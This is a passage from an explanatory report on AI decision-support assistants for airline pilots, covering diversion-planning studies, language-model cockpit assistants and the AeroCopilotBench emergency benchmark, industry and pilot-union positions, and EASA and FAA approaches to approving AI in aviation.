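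Seven of the eight said they would use such an assistant in service. Their criticisms were similar to those of the German pilots: the assistant displayed too much data and did not challenge their reasoning as a second pilot would. It also left out traffic at the airports, as in the Hanover scenario, and Bejarano and colleagues list traffic among the information to add.

In *Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation*, Hentati, Letouze and colleagues compared three kinds of assistance for a flight from Marseille to Munich in bad weather. Six pilots used a mock-up and told it whether to prioritise passenger comfort, airline profit or their own mental effort. One version offered three routes that favoured the pilot's first priority. Another offered one route for minor threats and three for other threats. The last offered two routes, each a different compromise between the priorities.

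The pilots preferred to be given three routes. They decided fastest with the version that could offer a single route, but Hentati and colleagues suspect that they sometimes accepted that route because they had nothing to compare it with. The study had only six pilots and no statistical tests, so these results are tentative. A short decision time can mean that the advice is clear or that pilots have stopped looking for alternatives, so developers should not treat it as a measure of success on its own.

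The mock-up also displayed safety as a bar fixed at 100%, because the software was supposed to offer only safe routes. The bar would have read 100% even if the software was using an old forecast. A display like this discourages crews from checking whether a route is safe, which is the check they most need to make.

### Whether to recommend an airport

*Beyond Recommendations* argues that an assistant should support the steps leading to a decision instead of supplying the answer. A pilot who starts from the situation considers what matters and then looks for an airport that fits, whereas one who starts from a recommendation tends to look for reasons to accept or reject it and may never think of a factor that the software leaves out. Checking a recommendation also takes time, which may be why pilots decided no faster with recommendations alone than with continuous support.

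The case for recommendations is strongest when time is short and the best option is hard to find. One pilot pointed out that comparing airports thoroughly can take hours when there is fuel for only half an hour, so pilots rely on gut feeling. That led crews to the long runway at Colorado Springs. While the NASA study was under way, a UPS 747 with a cargo fire crashed in Dubai after its crew turned back to their departure airport, although closer ones were available. Pilots under stress also overlook options, as the Ryanair crew overlooked Newcastle. A ranked list could have shown them such airports.

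NASA's results and the German ones conflict less than they seem to. NASA's simplest aid was a list of airports, and crews had to open a separate page to see each one's weather. The German baseline already showed the weather, runways and fuel in one table. Much of the time that NASA's crews saved in bad weather may therefore have come from having the information in one place, which a good table without a ranking could also have provided. Meuleau and colleagues also tested an intermediate aid that ranked the airports but gave no route, but they do not report separate decision times for it.

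The choice between the two approaches also depends on whether the software or the crew is more likely to have the missing information. The planner calculated how wind and damage would combine on each runway, which the crews judged badly. At Hanover the pilots were better placed, because they could work out where the other aircraft would go. A recommendation is most useful when the problem is mainly calculation, and it is most dangerous when the answer depends on data the software doesn't have.

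Zhang, who led the German experiment, concludes that recommendations can help if they come towards the end of the decision. A captain who took part compared this with good practice between two pilots, in which the captain asks for the first officer's view before naming a preferred airport. If the captain names one first, the first officer will probably agree. An assistant could likewise show its recommendation only after the crew had named their own choice, and any difference would give them a reason to reconsider.

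A delay that is harmless after an airport closure could be fatal when the cabin is filling with smoke. Pilots using the German assistant already selected the type of emergency, so it could show recommendations immediately for a fire and delay them for a closed airport. Crews would then get advice soonest in the emergencies that left them the least time to check it. For those emergencies, the software would need strict limits on what it could recommend, and crews would need enough practice with it in normal flight to know what it leaves out.

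## Language models as cockpit assistants

The German diversion assistant scored airports with a formula, so it could consider only the factors in its table. A language model isn't restricted to a fixed set of factors. Its developers train it on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it can read a manual, a weather report or a pilot's question and answer in plain words. It will also answer when several things have failed at once and no checklist covers the combination. Pilots may need help most in such situations, but developers can't check the answers against an approved procedure, because none exists.

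A language model can also answer the same question differently on two runs. It writes one word or part of a word at a time, calculating how likely each possible continuation is. The software usually picks one partly at random, and a different pick early on can change the rest of the answer. A weighted sum always gives the same ranking for the same inputs, so a developer needs to check each case only once. A language model that gets a case right once may still get it wrong the next time.

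### Searching the manuals during an emergency

Developers can make invented answers less likely by giving the model passages from the right manual, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. *LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Stanford University assistant that does this for a simulated Airbus A320neo. Software cuts the aircraft's manuals into short, overlapping passages and turns each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a warning comes on or the pilot asks a question, the software converts the current situation into numbers in the same way and finds the ten passages that match best. It passes these to the language model, along with flight data, warning messages, and the weather and runways at nearby airports. The model then writes a short recommendation.

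Three professional pilots tried the assistant in two simulated emergencies. In one, the fuel in the two wings was out of balance on a flight from Miami to San Francisco. The assistant listed airports to divert to and suggested a possible leak, the diagnosis that the Air Transat crew missed in 2001. In the other, two hydraulic pumps failed on final approach to Seattle in poor weather. The assistant advised the pilots to land, because more systems might fail if they stayed in the air.

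All three pilots valued the help with comparing airports. They wanted to speak to the assistant instead of typing, and they asked the developers to add airport notices because the assistant could recommend a closed runway without them. Pilots who followed the advice resolved the emergencies sooner, but Schlichting and colleagues don't treat the faster resolution as proof of success. They also report no test in which the assistant gave wrong advice.

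The same laboratory later tested an assistant in the air with the US Air Force Test Pilot School. The assistant runs on an iPad and searches checklists and manuals within seconds, according to *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots* (Beach, 2026). Twenty-four pilots from the school flew two scenarios in a Learjet 25, once with the assistant and once without it. The researchers used a full-motion simulator for failures too dangerous to stage in flight. They wanted to measure how the assistant affected workload, decisions and the diagnosis of confusing faults.

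The researchers were still analysing the results in January 2026, according to FlightGlobal, and do not appear to have published any since. The trial therefore provides no evidence yet that the assistant makes emergencies easier or safer to handle.

When the results appear, the order of the flights will matter, as in DLR's test of AIR-DA. If the two scenarios differ, pilots may also have had the assistant in the easier one. Twenty-four pilots are enough to reveal a large change in workload, but too few to show that the advice rarely misleads them. Even if none of the 24 followed a wrong answer, the true rate of doing so could be as high as 12%, at 95% confidence. Test-pilot students are learning to find faults in new equipment, so they may question the advice more than an airline crew would.

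Beach quotes a student as saying that the flights helped him understand which information pilots trusted and what follow-up questions they asked under pressure. Follow-up questions are a new problem for validation. A route planner receives a position and a destination, whereas a pilot might ask a language model "Why are the tanks uneven?" or "Is it all right to open the crossfeed?" The wording of the second question may lead the model to say yes. Developers therefore have to test many wordings of each question as well as many situations.

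An assistant in an airliner also can't count on an internet connection. *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (Dantas, 2026) describes a tool for searching manuals that runs offline, using three freely available models. Three Brazilian fighter pilots gave its answers to five questions average ratings between 4.0 and 4.4 out of 5. The tool's main weakness was the relevance of the passages it retrieved, which a better language model would not fix if the search remained the same.

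### How AeroCopilotBench scores an emergency

*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, though without pilots. Twelve language models were given 73 emergency tasks on two light aircraft, the single-engine Cessna 172S and the twin-engine Piper PA-44-180. The tasks included engine failures, fires, electrical faults and landing gear that would not extend. Each model attempted every task three times, for 219 runs per model and 2,628 in all.

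The model acts as the pilot who monitors the systems in a simulated cockpit, reading instruments and setting switches while an imaginary captain flies. A planning assistant would leave the switches to the crew, but each setting corresponds to a step that such an assistant would recommend. The test therefore shows what advice a crew might receive, but not whether they would catch a mistake in it.

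The simulator restarts the engine only if the model has made the necessary fuel and ignition settings, and puts out a fire only if the model has first taken the right steps. Yuan and colleagues took these rules from each aircraft's handbook, along with 259 safety constraints across the tasks. For example, the model must never shut down the Piper's working engine. The model can break a constraint without any warning from the simulator, and undoing the action later does not erase the violation.

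Each task has a set of final goals, some of which are critical. In an engine restart, a running engine might be a critical goal, but not the correct position of a fuel pump switch. A run succeeds only if the model meets every goal without ever breaking a safety constraint. Yuan and colleagues call the share of runs that succeed the safety-gated success rate. Their stricter consistency score counts a task only if the model succeeds in all three runs.

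The table shows the five best models and the weakest.

| Model | Safety-gated success | Tasks solved in all three runs | Runs without a safety violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 72.6% | 53.4% | 97.3% |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 59.4% | 42.5% | 99.5% |
| qwen3.7-max | 58.9% | 50.7% | 90.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 53.0% | 41.1% | 96.3% |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 46.1% | 28.8% | 96.8% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12.3% | 2.7% | 79.9% |

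GPT-5.6-sol attempted 73 tasks three times each and succeeded in 159 of the 219 runs. It solved 39 tasks every time, which accounts for 117 of the successes. The other 42 came from the remaining 34 tasks, with at most two on each, so on at least 21 tasks the model succeeded in some runs and failed in others. A pilot would see only one run and could not tell from it whether another would have gone differently.

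Across all 12 models, 1,604 runs failed. In two-thirds of them, the model met all the critical goals but left something else undone, and in nearly a third, it missed a critical goal. In just 20 runs, the model completed the whole procedure but broke a safety constraint.

The steps a model omitted were often ones it could perform. GPT-5.6-sol omitted 25 steps in its failed runs, but it took 22 of them in another run of the same task. Yuan and colleagues also read 557 failed runs by four of the other models. In 54% of these runs, the model left out or reversed a step without giving a reason, although it had usually handled that step correctly in another run of the same kind of emergency. In 39%, it gave a reason for departing from the handbook.

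An incomplete procedure can be harmless or disastrous. In one simulated electrical fire on the Cessna, deepseek-v4-pro switched off almost everything but left the standby battery connected, writing that it should probably stay ready "for normal operation". As a result, the fire kept burning. The model checked the fire warning five times afterwards and found it on every time, but reasoned that the light might stay on until a reset. It then opened the air vents and restored electrical power, both of which the handbook forbids while a fire is burning. Air Transat's crew had similarly suspected a computer error when the fuel readings were correct.

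### An engine fire on the Piper

The engine fire on the Piper is a good example because it involves fuel and engine controls and most models got it wrong. The handbook requires these settings on the burning engine:

1. Turn the fuel selector off.
2. Move the throttle to idle.
3. Feather the propeller, which turns the blades edge-on to the air to reduce drag.
4. Move the mixture control to cut-off, so that no more fuel enters the engine.
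5. Open the cowl flap, a small door that lets air out of the engine compartment.

The model must also leave the other engine running, with its throttle open. It must not set both fuel selectors to crossfeed or choose a speed below 56 knots, the slowest at which the aircraft remains controllable on one engine. The four versions of the task differ in which engine is on fire and how the fuel pumps are set. Each model had 12 attempts in total.

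GPT-5.6-sol put out the engine fire on the Cessna in all six attempts, but succeeded in one attempt on the Piper. No model did better on the Piper than on the Cessna. The best result on the Piper was eight successes in 12 attempts, by gemini-3.5-flash.

The usual mistake was closing the cowl flap. Qwen3.7-max did this in all 11 of its failures, to starve the fire of air, and two other models gave the same reason in most of theirs. This contradicts the handbook for this aircraft, but the reason sounds sensible, and a pilot under stress might well accept it. A model that completed the first four steps correctly and then closed the flap would have failed the task.

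This mistake also limits how much developers can gain by running a model several times and taking the majority answer. If a model gets a step right 90% of the time and its errors are random, the majority of three runs will be right 97% of the time. But if it gets the step right only once in 12 attempts, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. Majority voting therefore corrects occasional errors but makes frequent ones more likely. Relying on agreement between different models would not be much safer here, since several of them made the same mistake.

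GPT-5.6-sol was the best model overall, but it restarted the Cessna's engine in flight in only 22 of 30 attempts. Gemini-3.5-flash succeeded in all 30 and qwen3.7-max in 29. An airline that chose its assistant by overall score would get one that is worse at handling this emergency than the other two.

### Models without a handbook

The models had weather, airport, performance and regulatory data, but no handbook text and no way to look up a checklist, so they had to recall the emergency procedures from training. A real assistant would search the manuals, as the Stanford one does, so the benchmark probably understates what such a system could achieve. A handbook page should correct errors like the cowl flap one. It might also reduce omissions, because the model could compare its actions with the list, but Yuan and colleagues did not test this.

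GPT-5.6-sol, the strongest model Yuan and colleagues tested, scored 72.6% working from memory. It is no longer among the most capable models, and although the study gives no scores for later ones, the best models in December 2026 would probably do better. Their scores on individual emergencies would matter more than their average, because in this study models with higher overall scores improved much less on emergencies where several models shared a misconception. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded 40% of the time on the 20 tasks from those emergencies, compared with 80% on 20 other tasks that the weakest models had found equally hard.

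Tests of aviation knowledge are a poor substitute for testing models on cockpit tasks. *Pre-Flight* (Brooker, 2026) introduced a benchmark of operational knowledge. The best model scored 82.7% on it, up from roughly 75% for models in early 2025, according to OpenTrain AI. Aviation professionals scored about 95% in a small, informal quiz. When Yuan and colleagues gave 1,200 multiple-choice questions to six of the models they tested, deepseek-v4-pro and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B scored about the same. In the cockpit tasks, however, deepseek-v4-pro succeeded in 46% of runs and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B in only 19%.

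The benchmark includes no pilots for comparison, so it can't show whether a model is worse than a person working from memory. A human crew might also fail under these rules by leaving a switch in the wrong position. The benchmark covers light aircraft, and none of its tasks requires a model to predict arrival fuel or choose take-off thrust. It is far too small to support the probabilities that regulators use, since a model that broke no safety constraint in 219 runs could still have a true violation rate of 1.4%.

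### Industry plans and pilots' objections

Manufacturers are nevertheless preparing to use language models. On 28 May 2026, Airbus (2026) announced a partnership with the French company Mistral AI, covering work from aircraft design to "on-board capabilities". MD80.it's *Airbus stringe una partnership con Mistral AI* (2026), which reproduces the announcement in Italian, lists technical documents and engineering support among the uses. Airbus is also exploring on-board functions such as automatic object recognition. Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance* (2026) reports that an Airbus specialist has since named pilot assistance as one of the first applications. Airbus has not announced a cockpit adviser for airline service under the agreement.

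*AviationLMM* (2026) proposes a broader system, a "virtual co-pilot" that would combine aircraft data, checklists and the crew's conversations with controllers, and issue alerts within half a second. The paper offers no evidence about how crews would use such a system.

FOR-DEC AI, a narrower product from the Spanish company Kairós Aeroespacial, guides crews through a decision method that many airlines already teach: facts, options, risks, decision, execution and check. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the product was one of ten finalists, from 50 entries, in a competition run by the European regulator EASA. Kairós has not made clear how much the product relies on a language model.

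Kairos Aeroespacial's investor brochure, *FOR-DEC Operational Decision-Support System*, mentions validation in an A350 simulator but gives no results. It also presents the system as compatible with electronic flight bags and gives smoke in the cockpit as an example use. Those two goals are hard to combine, because poor advice to a crew with smoke on board could do far more harm than the "minor" limit for tablet applications allows.

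Pilots' unions object partly to how such systems work and partly to what airlines might do with them. *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, a December 2025 position paper by the European and international pilots' associations ECA and IFALPA, accepts AI as support. It requires an assistant to offer options and never "a fixed outcome", to show how it selected them, and to give a confidence level for each. The associations reject systems whose reasoning nobody can trace. They also want investigators to be able to reconstruct what was on a pilot's screen, which matters more when running the system again might produce different text.

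The German diversion experiment partly supports the demand for options rather than recommendations, since pilots who received recommendations were more likely to overlook the traffic at Hanover. But options can influence pilots too, as the coloured runway warnings did. A confidence figure helps only if developers have checked it against results, as with the ranges for arrival fuel.

Kairós responds to the concern about control by saying "The pilot remains the decision-maker", and says its software makes its reasoning traceable. But a model's written explanation may reveal little. In AeroCopilotBench's 557 failed runs, the model gave no visible reason for 63% of the 1,580 unmet goals and safety violations. When it did give a reason, as with the cowl flap, the reason could be easy to follow but wrong. Tracing the reasoning to a page of the manual, which a pilot can check, is more useful than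 tracing it only to the model's own explanation.

The larger dispute is over proposals to let one pilot manage the cockpit during cruise while the other rests, and later to let one pilot fly alone. ALPA (2026), the union for airline pilots in the United States and Canada, opposes these proposals and accuses Airbus of promoting the idea to sell aircraft. Its president, Jason Ambrosi, said in CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes* that technology can improve safety but will never replace the pilots on an aircraft.

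CNN also interviewed Matthew George, chief executive of Merlin Labs, whose system flies the aircraft itself. He blamed human error for 80% of accidents and said that his company wants to put AI alongside pilots, with pilotless passenger flights still far off. Accident statistics rarely count the flights on which a second pilot caught a mistake, so the 80% figure does not settle whether AI could replace that pilot. Mykel Kochenderfer, who leads the Stanford laboratory, told CNN that AI assistance is promising but that the industry has "a long way to go" in hardening the technology and earning trust. The unions have an interest in protecting pilots' jobs, and the companies have an interest in selling their systems. The trials so far give no reason to treat an assistant as a replacement for the second pilot, who is also expected to help catch its mistakes.

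### Which defences suit a language model

Retrieving text from approved manuals guards against misremembered procedures only if the search finds the right page. Suppose the Air Transat crew had asked an assistant for help with a fuel imbalance. The search would probably have ranked the imbalance checklist first, and the leak checklist might have appeared lower. The assistant would then have accurately quoted an approved instruction to open the crossfeed, and following it would have worsened the fuel loss. To avoid this, the software would have to search using both the pilot's words and the aircraft's data, including the growing gap between the fuel that should remain after the recorded burn and the fuel shown on the gauges.

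The assistant should also display the approved checklist word for word. If the model rewrites the checklist, it can omit a step on one run and include it on the next. The model would only have to choose the right checklist if ordinary software displayed the complete list and marked each step as the crew completed it. This would address the most common failure in AeroCopilotBench.

Finding the right checklist is much easier to test than writing advice. With 200 checklists and 50 descriptions of each problem, developers could run 10,000 searches automatically. If every search found the right checklist, the error rate for similar descriptions would be below about one in 3,300, at 95% confidence. The result would apply only to that version of the model, the search software and the manuals, so developers would have to repeat the test after updating any of them. The test would also provide little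 evidence of how well the search works when a crew describes a problem in a way the developers had not imagined.

The model should call a separate certified calculator for numbers instead of working them out in text. The calculator should take weight, fuel and temperature directly from the aircraft where it can. Otherwise the model could copy the wrong figure from a document, as the pilots at Belfast may have done. A simple runtime monitor could then block any answer containing a figure that did not come from the calculator or an approved page.

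Giving the model a calculator doesn't ensure that it sets up the right calculation. One of the Stanford test questions was "What's our current fuel endurance?" For the Air Transat crew at 05:48, the answer was 70 minutes at the normal engine flow but only 28 at the actual rate of loss. For a question like this, developers should choose the method in advance and have the assistant display the rate it used.

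An assistant also needs to refuse questions outside its operational domain, such as those about another aircraft type or a failure that its manuals don't cover. ECA and IFALPA warn that a system may instead make up a solution without making this clear to the user. The model's own judgement is a weak safeguard, because a model that misreads a fire warning may also misjudge whether it understands the situation. Fixed rules can check the aircraft type, the edition of the manual and the active warnings against a list of approved cases. (The next section covers how regulators propose to treat language models.)

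If the assistant strictly refuses to advise outside the approved cases, a crew with several simultaneous failures may get no plan from it when they most want help. It could still show the relevant manual pages and the calculator's figures. That would save the crew time searching, but the assistant could not advise on situations nobody scripted, which is a language model's main advantage over an electronic checklist. Developers who want to keep that ability need evidence from crews facing unfamiliar combinations of failures, including cases in which the advice is wrong. The Learjet trial has not yet reported even whether pilots diagnosed its two scenarios better with the assistant.

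## Proposed approval rules for AI that advises pilots

A developer who wanted to offer a cockpit language model to European airlines in 2026 would find plenty of guidance on AI but no finished rules. The European regulator, EASA, had published draft rules, but Ryan reported that by September it had still not answered the comments on them. The FAA decides what evidence it needs one project at a time. Engineers cannot check a trained model the way they check ordinary airborne software, which is a problem for both regulators.

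Under DO-178C, engineers trace each requirement to the code and to a test. A neural network calculates its output from many numbers, called weights, which an algorithm adjusts during training, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that measuring test coverage doesn't help either. A test of an ordinary program runs some lines and skips others, so engineers can use coverage to find untested code. But every input to a neural network exercises the whole network to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage.

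Aviation Today (2021) reported that EASA had concluded that developers should provide evidence about the data and the learning process. EASA saw the main difficulty as showing that a model trained on a sample will also work on data it has never processed.

### EASA's levels of authority

EASA sorts AI systems by how authority is divided between the software and its user. EASA (2026) described four levels to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September, and Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists the sublevels. The cockpit examples in the table are illustrative.

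| Level | Division of authority | Cockpit example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Software analyses information in the background, with no link to a decision | Sorting recorded fuel data |
| 1A | The pilot decides, and software adds information | A map of predicted turbulence |
| 1B | The pilot decides, and software helps with the choice | A recommended diversion airport |
| 2A | Software acts to help the pilot reach a goal, and the pilot can override it | Automatic speed changes on an agreed route |
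| 2B | Software and pilot work on a shared goal and adjust to each other, and the pilot can override | Dividing up the tasks in an emergency |
| 3A | Software decides and acts, but a person can step in | A flight supervised from the ground |
| 3B | Software decides and acts, and nobody can override it | A flight with no human supervision |

Planning assistants belong at Level 1B. The level depends on how people use the software, so the same program can be at different levels. NASA's CHAP-E is at Level 1B when it only warns pilots that the landing gear is late, and at Level 2 or above when it flies the approach itself.

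The level shows only who decides, so EASA also grades each system by how severe the effects of its failure could be. At first it will accept learned components only at software level C or below, which rules out any whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that a developer cannot get a lower grade just because the learned component is a small part of a larger system. A learned planner that could send a damaged aircraft to the wrong runway would probably be excluded, even though the pilot makes the final choice.

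EASA's latest guidance paper proposes to recognise a "net safety benefit", according to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of the paper's opening chapters. If an AI system clearly makes flying safer overall, EASA could lower the required assurance by one level, though never for the most catastrophic failures.

This would address a weakness in failure analysis, which counts the mistakes an assistant causes but not those it prevents. Suppose crews choose an unsuitable airport in 10 of every 1,000 diversions without an assistant and in 4 with one, and the assistant's advice causes 2 of those 4. Failure analysis would count those 2 but not the overall reduction of 6. The reduction would be difficult to prove, however, because researchers would need about 3,000 diversions with the assistant and 3,000 without to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

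### Assurance, explainability, human factors and ethics

EASA groups its requirements under four themes. One of these, AI assurance, is the evidence that the system works safely within its operational domain, and it includes controls on the data.

Explainability means giving people understandable and reliable information about how the system reached its result, in time for them to use it. EASA separates what pilots need from what engineers and investigators need. A pilot might need to know that an airport ranks low because of its crosswind, while an investigator needs the version of the model, its inputs and what it displayed. EASA also expects the system to record data for investigations, which partly meets the demand from pilots' associations that investigators be able to reconstruct what was on the screen.

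More explanation does not always make advice safer. In the experiment by Ho and colleagues, convincing reasons may have led pilots to trust the planner too much. Developers should therefore test explanations of wrong recommendations as well as right ones.

The human factors requirements cover training, responsibility, alerts, and how pilots override the system and recover from its mistakes. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a presentation by Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, indicates that over-reliance now falls under human factors instead of ethics. This is sensible because researchers can measure over-reliance in a simulator.

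Ethics covers privacy, unfair bias, and effects on society and the environment. It also covers the loss of skills, which matters for pilots who stop planning descents or diversions themselves. In a survey EASA (2025) published, aviation professionals rated their acceptance of eight hypothetical uses of AI at 4.4 out of 7 on average. About two-thirds rejected at least one use, and respondents worried that people would lose skills as AI took over tasks.

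### Where each document stands

EASA has issued non-binding guidance in concept papers, where it develops its approach, and draft rules in notices of proposed amendment (NPAs).

| Document | Date | Coverage | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper Issue 2 | March 2024 | Machine learning at Levels 1 and 2 | Published as guidance |
| NPA 2025-07 | 10 November 2025 | General requirements for data-driven AI at Levels 1 and 2 | Comments closed in March 2026, replies pending in September |
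| Concept Paper Proposed Issue 3 | 3 June 2026 | Adds symbolic AI, reinforcement learning and Level 3 | Comments closed on 12 August 2026 |
| Second NPA | Planned | Applies the general requirements to each area of aviation | Still to come in September 2026 |

In Issue 2, EASA allows its guidance to support approvals before binding rules exist. EASA can agree special conditions with a manufacturer for a particular project. An airline that wants to use a tablet application must still follow the existing rules for electronic flight bags, whether or not the application contains AI.

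The second NPA matters most to airlines because it will connect the general requirements to the rules they already follow. When the first NPA appeared, EASA planned to publish the second in 2026, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Until the second is published, an airline cannot know how much evidence it would need for, for example, a tablet-based learned fuel model whose failure would have minor effects.

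### What the EU AI Act changes

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets requirements for high-risk AI in many industries. These apply to aircraft only indirectly, through Article 108, which requires the European Commission to take them into account when it writes aviation rules for AI "safety components". EASA drafted NPA 2025-07 in response. Article 108 came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the *Article 108* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

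An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on the same day and postponed the high-risk requirements (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). For AI in regulated products, they now apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than before. The Omnibus also extended the Article 108 duty to seven more articles of the EU's main aviation law, listed in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. Two of them concern air operations, which include airlines' use of tablet applications. None of these changes sets a deadline for EASA's own AI rules.

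The Omnibus also narrows the meaning of a safety component. According to the introduction to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if the provider intends it only to assist users or optimise performance. A tool that warns of a coming fuel emergency would therefore probably count as a safety component, while one that recommends a cost index to save fuel probably would not.

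A tool that advises pilots on diversion airports is harder to classify, because its developer could describe it as a safety tool or as a convenience for busy pilots. If classification depends on the developer's stated purpose, the developer has a reason to call it a convenience. EASA could still regulate the tool under ordinary aviation law, and the agency's severity grading would be a better guide than stated purpose because it is based on the consequences of wrong advice.

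### Learning assurance for a fuel-burn model

Under EASA's process for trained models, called learning assurance, developers have to show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model reaches a stated level of performance on new data. For example, a developer could follow these steps for a model that predicts a Boeing 737's fuel burn from recorded flights.

The developer writes down the model's operational domain, which is the set of conditions in which it is meant to work. For example, the domain might be one version of the 737 with both engines running, at weights from 45 to 79 tonnes and altitudes from 20,000 to 41,000 feet. Nobody can trace a prediction to a written rule, so the developer argues that the model works throughout this domain. Software should withhold the prediction when the aircraft is outside the domain.

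**Data.** The recordings must represent the whole domain, including unusual conditions. If the developer divides weight, altitude, speed, temperature and engine wear into ten bands each, there are 100,000 combinations, and ordinary flights will leave many of them empty, possibly including important ones. After a loss of cabin pressure, for example, crews descend to about 10,000 feet, where a jet burns much more fuel per mile, and airlines have few recordings of long flights at that height. The developer must either find other data, such as the manufacturer's performance tables, or leave such flights out of the domain, in which case the crew gets no prediction when they need to know how far they can fly.

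The developer also checks the source and accuracy of the data, because a model trained on readings from a faulty fuel meter would learn the wrong fuel burn. The developer then divides the recordings into separate sets for training, adjusting and finally testing the model. Each flight has to stay in one set, because fuel readings a second apart are almost identical and a model trained on half of a flight would do misleadingly well on the other half.

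**Training.** EASA's early guidance concentrates on supervised learning, in which the developer supplies inputs along with the correct answers. Here the correct answers are the amounts of fuel the aircraft actually burned. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights to reduce its errors. The developer trains the model on the ground and freezes it before installing it. The developer also records the data, settings and software used so that engineers can later trace the cause of a fault.

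**Evidence of generalisation.** Generalisation means performing well on data that played no part in training. EASA asks developers to put a number on it. Suppose the model is wrong by more than 3% on 100 of 10,000 test flights, an observed error rate of 1%. A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit on the true rate, at 95% confidence:

true rate ≤ observed rate + √(ln 20 ÷ (2 × number of test flights))

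With 10,000 flights, the added margin is 1.2 percentage points, so the true rate is at most 2.2%. A sharper method for this kind of count lowers the limit to about 1.2%. Such a limit is useful for fuel planning, but it is far above the rates that regulators want for serious failures. To show that a dangerous error occurs on fewer than one flight in 100,000, the developer would need about 300,000 test flights without such an error.

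The calculation also assumes that future flights will resemble the test flights. If the airline starts flying to high-altitude airports in hot countries, the 2.2% limit no longer applies, however many flights the developer tested.

**Robustness and installation.** Small changes in the input should not cause large changes in the prediction. In TAP, steps in the fuel reading caused large changes in the estimated savings. A developer can test for this problem by adding similar steps, and noise, to the test data. The developer must also check that the model gives the same answers after engineers convert it to run on the aircraft's computer, which may store numbers less precisely than the training computer.

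**Monitoring in service.** The airline keeps comparing predicted with actual fuel burn, because engines wear and operations change. If the error on a single flight typically varies by 2%, a lasting shift of 1% would be invisible on one flight but clear in the average over 100 flights, which varies by only about 0.2%. This monitoring finds gradual changes but may never reveal a rare, dangerous error. EASA told Halldale that a model may not continue learning in flight. The developer has to retrain it on the ground and introduce the new version through a controlled process. The developer should also repeat the old tests, since improving predictions for old engines might worsen those for new ones.

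EASA's guidance leaves much of the method to the developer. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA sets objectives but gives little guidance on how to turn assumptions about flight operations into requirements for a model. EASA's MLEAP research project has studied practical ways to measure generalisation, robustness and the completeness of data.

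### Which planning assistants count as AI

Whether a developer needs any of this evidence depends on how the assistant works. The table shows how four kinds would probably fare.

| Assistant | Example | 2025 draft rules | Proposed Issue 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written formula or optimiser | The weighted airport score in the German experiment | Not covered | Probably not covered, though search methods may be |
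| Symbolic planner | CHAP-E's hierarchy of tasks and conditions | Not covered | Covered |
| Learned fuel-burn model | A model trained on recorded flights | Covered | Covered |
| Language model | Stanford's manual-searching assistant | Unclear | Covered, according to mefby |

The German researchers called their diversion assistant AI, although it scored airports with a hand-written formula. According to mefby, EASA distinguishes symbolic AI, which derives conclusions from stored knowledge, from ordinary programs, in which people wrote every rule. The scoring formula counts as an ordinary program under that distinction.

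Optimisers are harder to classify. Waller's presentation lists "search and optimisation methods" under symbolic AI. That description could fit TAP's genetic algorithm and the Emergency Landing Planner's A* search. Read broadly, it could even include an FMS that calculates the most economical speed. Developers of conventional flight software will need a clearer boundary before EASA turns this part of its guidance into rules.

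Machine learning also includes methods simpler than neural networks. Waller gives the example of regression analysis, which fits a curve to data. Jeppesen builds a fuel curve for each aircraft from recorded flights, so its cost-index adviser might fall under the data-driven rules even if it contains no neural network.

Language models are a kind of machine learning, but EASA has classed them as hybrid AI, which combines learning with symbolic methods. The guidance in Issue 2 did not yet cover this category. According to mefby, Issue 3 would allow ready-made language models with strict limits on severity and careful testing.

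Learning assurance is poorly suited to a purchased language model, because the developer of a cockpit assistant usually cannot inspect the model's training text, let alone show that it represents the operational domain. The developer therefore has to rely mainly on testing the complete assistant and restricting what it can do.

These categories do not reflect how dangerous a tool is. A hand-written scoring formula that leaves out airport congestion can recommend the same full airport as a neural network, but only the network's developer would face the AI rules. It makes sense to require evidence about training data only for the network, since the formula has none, but much less sense to limit evidence about pilots in the same way, since pilots can over-rely on either tool. The simulator experiments on wrong routes and false warnings used no machine learning.

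### The American approach

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, avoids part of this problem by treating questions about how people work with automation as ordinary human factors questions, unless AI creates a new risk. The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for trained models, because they already require a system to do its job without causing unacceptable hazards. But it lacks an agreed way to show that a model nobody designed line by line meets this requirement.

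The roadmap separates "learned" AI, which developers freeze before use, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in service. The FAA is working on learned AI first, starting with uses where a failure would do little harm. It also holds that AI cannot be a copilot or crew member, and objects to describing it as a person because that language blurs who is responsible and suggests that the software will fail the way a human does.

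EASA, by contrast, uses the term "human-AI teaming" at Level 2. The difference is partly in wording, since EASA also keeps the human in control at that level. But the FAA's concern about false expectations is well founded. A pilot might reasonably expect a colleague who has just recalled an emergency procedure correctly to do so again, but the language models in AeroCopilotBench were not that consistent.

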